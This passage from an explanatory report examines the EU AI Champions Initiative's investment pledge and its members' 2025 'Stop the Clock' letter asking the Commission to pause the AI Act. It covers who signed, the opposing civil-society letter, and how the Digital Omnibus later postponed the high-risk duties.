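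How large the investors' offer looks depends on the comparison. It averages €30 billion a year, about twice the venture funding that European AI companies received in 2025. Tech.eu's *Investment in European startups surges to $81BN, but Europe faces challenges* (2026) gives the investment firm Atomico's figure of $81 billion for European start-ups of all kinds, and €30 billion is a large sum beside that too. But it is only about 12% of the total AI investment in the EU in 2023, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, estimated at about €257 billion. That estimate includes public spending and the cost of putting AI to use in businesses. The investors' offer also covers companies that use AI, so venture funding alone is too narrow a comparison.

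Outsiders cannot easily check how much of the money has arrived. Warso and Keseru found in June 2026 that neither the Commission nor the participating companies had published details of how they would distribute it. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, notes in *The EU spends billions on AI, but can anyone track the money?* that there is also no public breakdown by investor. It says anyone who wants to follow the money has to piece it together from press releases.

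Commercial databases such as PitchBook and Dealroom would help a researcher trace investments by the ten named firms, although they are expensive and investors often keep their exact contributions confidential. They would be less useful for the other firms, which the press release does not name. The researcher would also have to decide which energy projects and takeovers count as AI investment. The organisers could settle most of these questions by publishing a list of deals. In July 2026, the initiative's main page still gave totals for its supporters' market value and jobs, but not for investment.

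## Which members asked for a pause of the AI Act

In an open letter titled "Stop the Clock", published on 3 July 2025, the EU AI Champions Initiative asked the European Commission to postpone the main duties of the AI Act by two years. About half of the companies on the launch list eventually signed. Siemens, SAP, Volkswagen and Deutsche Telekom did not, although the heads of Siemens and SAP have criticised the Act at least as sharply as the signatories.

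### What the signatories wanted

The signatories wrote to von der Leyen and three commissioners: Virkkunen, Stéphane Séjourné (industrial strategy) and Valdis Dombrovskis (the economy and simplifying EU law). They asked for a "clock-stop" on the duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The duties for general-purpose models were due to take effect a month later.

They complained generally about "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations", but the more concrete problem was that companies could not yet know how to comply. The technical standards that turn the Act's broad requirements into detailed instructions were still in preparation. The code of practice for general-purpose models was also unfinished. The Commission's AI Office had been due to publish this voluntary guide in early May, according to Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models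 and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025).

Besides time to prepare, the signatories wanted the Commission to use the two years for "further simplification" of the rules. They said they had detailed proposals but did not set them out in the letter. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* concluded that they accepted the legislation and objected only to its mechanics. That reading is generous, because although they accepted that AI needs regulation, their request to simplify the Act before it applied implies that they also objected to its content.

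In 2023, before the initiative existed, more than 150 managers at European companies asked EU lawmakers to reconsider the draft Act. Their letter, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), warned of damage to Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. It objected in particular to the European Parliament's plan to regulate the models behind generative AI regardless of how people use them.

### Why the number of signatories varies

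Press reports put the number of signatories anywhere from 44 to 50. The early list that RCR Wireless printed has 50 names: 46 companies, three associations and the initiative itself. Most of the published figures come from counting this list in different ways:

- 46 is the number of companies, and matches the "46 top executives" in The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025).
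- 49 includes the associations but leaves out the initiative. Quinn, in *Tech Leaders Call to ‘Stop the Clock’ on EU AI Act*, gave this figure.
- 50 is the whole list, as Pinsent Masons counted it.

SiliconANGLE took the lowest figure, 44, from the Financial Times, and it may reflect a slightly earlier version. heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* also gives 46 but says this includes associations, which does not match the printed list.

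The initiative's site now lists 58 signatories: 52 companies, five associations and zu Fürstenberg, who signed for the initiative. Six of the companies (Autone, Photoroom, Circus, CM.com, Freepik and TNG) added their names after the early list, as did the Dutch Startup Association and ASD, the trade association for Europe's aerospace and defence industries.

### The signatories and the launch list

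Of the 71 names on the launch list, 35 are among the signatories. Two others, Franke and Airbus Defence and Space, have parent companies that signed. If each pair of related companies counts as one, 35 of 68 signed, or just over half.

This table compares the letter with the launch list, using the same industries as before.

| Industry | On the launch list | Signed | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
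| AI start-ups | 13 | 11 | Autone, Black Forest Labs, Cradle, ElevenLabs, Ethon AI, Langdock, Mistral AI, Owkin, Parloa, Pelico, Photoroom |
| Software and telecoms | 11 | 6 | Celonis, Dassault Systèmes, Personio, Pigment, TomTom, United Internet |
| Cars and other manufacturing | 8 | 2 | Loh, Mercedes-Benz |
| Consumer goods and retail | 7 | 1 | Ravensburger |
| Banks, insurers and payments | 6 | 4 | Adyen, Alan, Axa, BNP Paribas |
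| Aerospace, defence and space | 5 | 2 | Airbus, Loft Orbital |
| Media, games and advertising | 5 | 2 | Publicis, Supercell |
| Energy | 4 | 2 | Siemens Energy, TotalEnergies |
| Transport and travel | 4 | 2 | Flix, Lufthansa |
| Health | 3 | 1 | Philips |
| Family holdings | 3 | 1 | Artemis |
| Chips | 2 | 1 | ASML |

Nearly all the AI start-ups signed, compared with 24 of the other 58 members. The first deadline, only weeks away, applied to developers of general-purpose models such as Mistral. But most of the start-ups build applications, so that deadline cannot explain the whole difference. Founders may find it easier to sign a letter at short notice than heads of large groups, who may have to consult lawyers and other board members first.

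Most carmakers and consumer goods companies did not sign. Volkswagen, Porsche, ZF, Heineken, Henkel and L'Oréal are absent from the signatories, as are Deutsche Bank and Infineon. RCR Wireless reported that no telecoms companies had signed. Deutsche Telekom and Orange did not, but United Internet did, and it owns the German mobile operator 1&1.

Among the companies General Catalyst has invested in, Mistral and Black Forest Labs signed, but Helsing did not. Helsing had less at stake, because the AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

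Christian Bruch, chief executive of Siemens Energy, signed the request for a pause, but Siemens itself did not. Some reports, including one in China Daily, wrongly list Siemens as a signatory. Siemens Energy makes turbines and grid equipment. Siemens spun it off in 2020, and the two companies appear separately on the launch list.

A missing signature is weak evidence of a company's views. Deel did not sign the clock-stop letter, but days earlier it had joined start-ups and investors in calling for a halt in a letter published by Sifted, Quinn reported. TomTom signed both. The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025) noted that SAP and Spotify belong to the initiative but did not sign the clock-stop letter. RTÉ's *Tech companies warn over EU AI regulation* described an earlier letter that both had signed with Meta and Ericsson, warning that fragmented rules could leave Europe behind in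 AI. That letter concerned decisions under EU data law, so it does not show that SAP or Spotify wanted the AI Act paused, but neither company looks like a defender of the existing rules.

### Siemens and SAP

Siemens is the only member with a known reason for not joining the call for a pause. Its chief executive, Roland Busch, told the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung in July 2025 that he had not signed a letter calling for one because it did not go far enough. According to osna.fm's *EU AI Rules Need a Reboot, Say Tech Giants*, he saw no point in stopping the process only to introduce a stricter version of the same law later, and wanted lawmakers to make substantive changes in the meantime.

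Reports of the interview differ on which letter he meant. osna.fm attributes it to various industry representatives, which fits the clock-stop letter. Business Today's *Siemens And SAP Chiefs Slam EU AI Laws For Hampering Innovation* (2025) describes it as a letter from Alphabet and Meta, neither of which signed the clock-stop letter. Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP* mentions the request from 46 European chief executives and a separate letter from companies including Google and Meta, and says Busch refused to sign the second.

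The clock-stop letter is the more likely candidate, because Siemens belonged to the coalition behind it and the interview appeared less than two weeks after the letter was published. The confusion may have started with a Reuters report, carried in Citizen Digital's *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules*, that named Alphabet, Meta, Mistral and ASML in one sentence as companies urging a delay. A reader could easily assume they had all signed the same letter.

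Busch refused to sign, but he and the signatories both wanted the rules changed. The signatories wanted this done during the pause. He differed from them more clearly on which law mattered. He called the Data Act, which governs how companies share and use data, "toxic" for digital business models, and argued that Europe should reform its data rules before spending heavily on data centres. The signatories mentioned "broader digital regulations" only in passing.

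In April 2026, while the EU was still negotiating changes to the AI Act, he said that most of Siemens' €1 billion investment in industrial AI would go to the United States because of Europe's regulatory burden, according to The Star's *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules* (2026). He had a reason to put this strongly during the negotiations, and Siemens may have other reasons to invest in the American market.

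SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, joined Busch in calling for the law to change, but he has not publicly explained why SAP did not sign. He also warned against copying the American strategy of building huge data centres, and said that a shortage of computing capacity had not delayed any SAP customer's AI project. These comments are in tension with the initiative's calls for more computing power, though SAP's customers mostly use business software and have different needs from a company training large models.

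SAP is more specific in Germany's lobbying register. In SAP's *AI Act Durchführungsgesetz* (2026), an entry on the German law that implements the AI Act, the company asks for:

- a sensible division of responsibility between the developers of large models, the providers of AI systems and the businesses that use them;
- consistency with the GDPR and the Data Act;
- a national law that follows the EU text without adding to it.

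The division of responsibility matters to SAP because the company sells businesses products built on other companies' models, so it could face duties that it can meet only with a model developer's help. A pause would only have delayed that problem.

### The case against a delay

Six days after the clock-stop letter, 43 organisations and nine individual experts sent the Commission EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). The signatories include Amnesty International, the European consumer organisation BEUC and Open Future, where Warso works.

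Companies said they needed more time because the standards were not ready. The strongest argument from EDRi and the other organisations was that industry itself was mainly responsible for the delay. If they are right, a pause would reward companies for being slow. The argument is weaker against the individual signatories, because a small start-up such as Langdock may have had no part in drafting the standards and would still have to comply without them.

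The organisations also feared that a delay could lead to weaker protections. They pointed to the Commission's first "omnibus" package, which was presented as simplification but which they said significantly diluted EU laws on corporate sustainability. The clock-stop letter partly supports this fear, because its signatories explicitly linked the postponement to changes in the rules. If late standards had been the only problem, they could have asked for a deadline tied to their publication.

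In their letter, the signatories seem to argue that simpler rules would still protect people. They said they were committed to "trustworthy, human-centric AI" and wanted the Commission to put the quality of regulation before speed. Silicon Canals (2025) reported that the pause was meant to produce rules that protect essential values without stifling innovation. The signatories' claim about simpler rules is hard to test without their detailed proposals, because simplification could mean removing a duplicate form or removing a safety check.

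Testing companies have taken a position between the two. TÜV Rheinland, a German company that inspects and certifies products, lobbied on the amendment in 2026. In its *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), the company supports legal certainty and workable procedures but insists that simplification must not lower the protection of consumers, safety and fundamental rights. It also has a commercial interest in mandatory checks by independent bodies.

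### What happened to the deadlines

The Commission refused the request the next day. "There is no grace period. There is no pause," its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists, according to the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). He explained that the Parliament and the member states had written the deadlines into law and that the Commission had to enforce them. But he left an opening by mentioning a simplification package planned for later that year. In September, a Commission official again ruled out an "overall moratorium", according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025).

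The code of practice for general-purpose models came out on 10 July 2025, a week after the letter, and the duties for those models began on 2 August as planned. However, these duties became enforceable for new models only a year later, according to King & Spalding (2025).

The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. The Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025, and the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied. The table compares the postponement with a two-year pause.

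| Duties | Original start | After a two-year pause | Actual start |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | August 2027 | 2 August 2025 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in hiring, education or credit | 2 August 2026 | August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2027 | August 2029 | 2 August 2028 |

The companies therefore gained 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for AI in products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the amendment also eased some requirements for certain types of business but banned more uses of AI. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause.

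It is hard to establish how much of this the letter achieved. The debate had begun before it was published. By early June 2025 Poland, which then chaired meetings of EU ministers, had suggested a postponement, and officials from the member states discussed simplification that month. The signatories welcomed "recent discussions" about a postponement, and American technology companies were also pressing for one.

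The late standards explain the outcome better than the letter does. Before the Commission's refusal, Virkkunen had said she might consider a delay if the guidance companies needed was not ready. The code for general-purpose models was ready just in time, and the duties for those models took effect as planned. The standards for high-risk systems were late, and the duties for those systems were postponed. At the July briefing, a journalist said that the standards were expected in summer 2026 and that Virkkunen wanted companies to have a year after that to comply. That would have moved the deadline to summer 2027, which is closer to the eventual date for stand-alone systems than the two-year pause would have been.

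The letter may still have helped. It showed governments that Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and BNP Paribas wanted a delay, which made it harder to dismiss the idea as an American campaign. The signatories got part of what they asked for, but without evidence from the negotiations, it is unclear whether the letter was a reason.

### Other joint appeals

Members of the initiative also lobby through other groups. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, presented a declaration by 39 chief executives at the European Parliament in Strasbourg on 9 September 2025. DIGITALEUROPE (2025) called for a lighter regulatory burden and a complete single market. The executives' letter, DIGITALEUROPE's *A CEO call for Europe’s competitiveness and security*, put more weight on investment and public procurement. It endorsed the Commission's general direction and asked for results within one to three years.

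Members that had taken different positions on the pause signed the joint call of May 2026, along with Ericsson and Nokia. Airbus, ASML and Mistral had signed the clock-stop letter, while SAP and Siemens had not. In Ericsson's *Europe's Tech Creators' Wake-Up Call*, the seven companies describe Europe's loss of competitiveness as a crisis "largely of our own making". heise online's *Wake-up call from industry* reports that they wanted flexible "guardrails" instead of rigid and fragmented rules. Busch and Klein signed the call, so Siemens and SAP were willing to join a public appeal when it asked for a broader change than a delay.

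The same seven companies and BMW took part in the Tech Creators Summit in Paris in December 2026, where the French presidency published a *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026). This time the companies also presented projects. Hürriyet Daily News reported that Mistral and ASML plan to develop European computing capacity, and that Siemens and BMW plan to set up chip design centres with Airbus and ASML. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects, together worth more than €3 billion.
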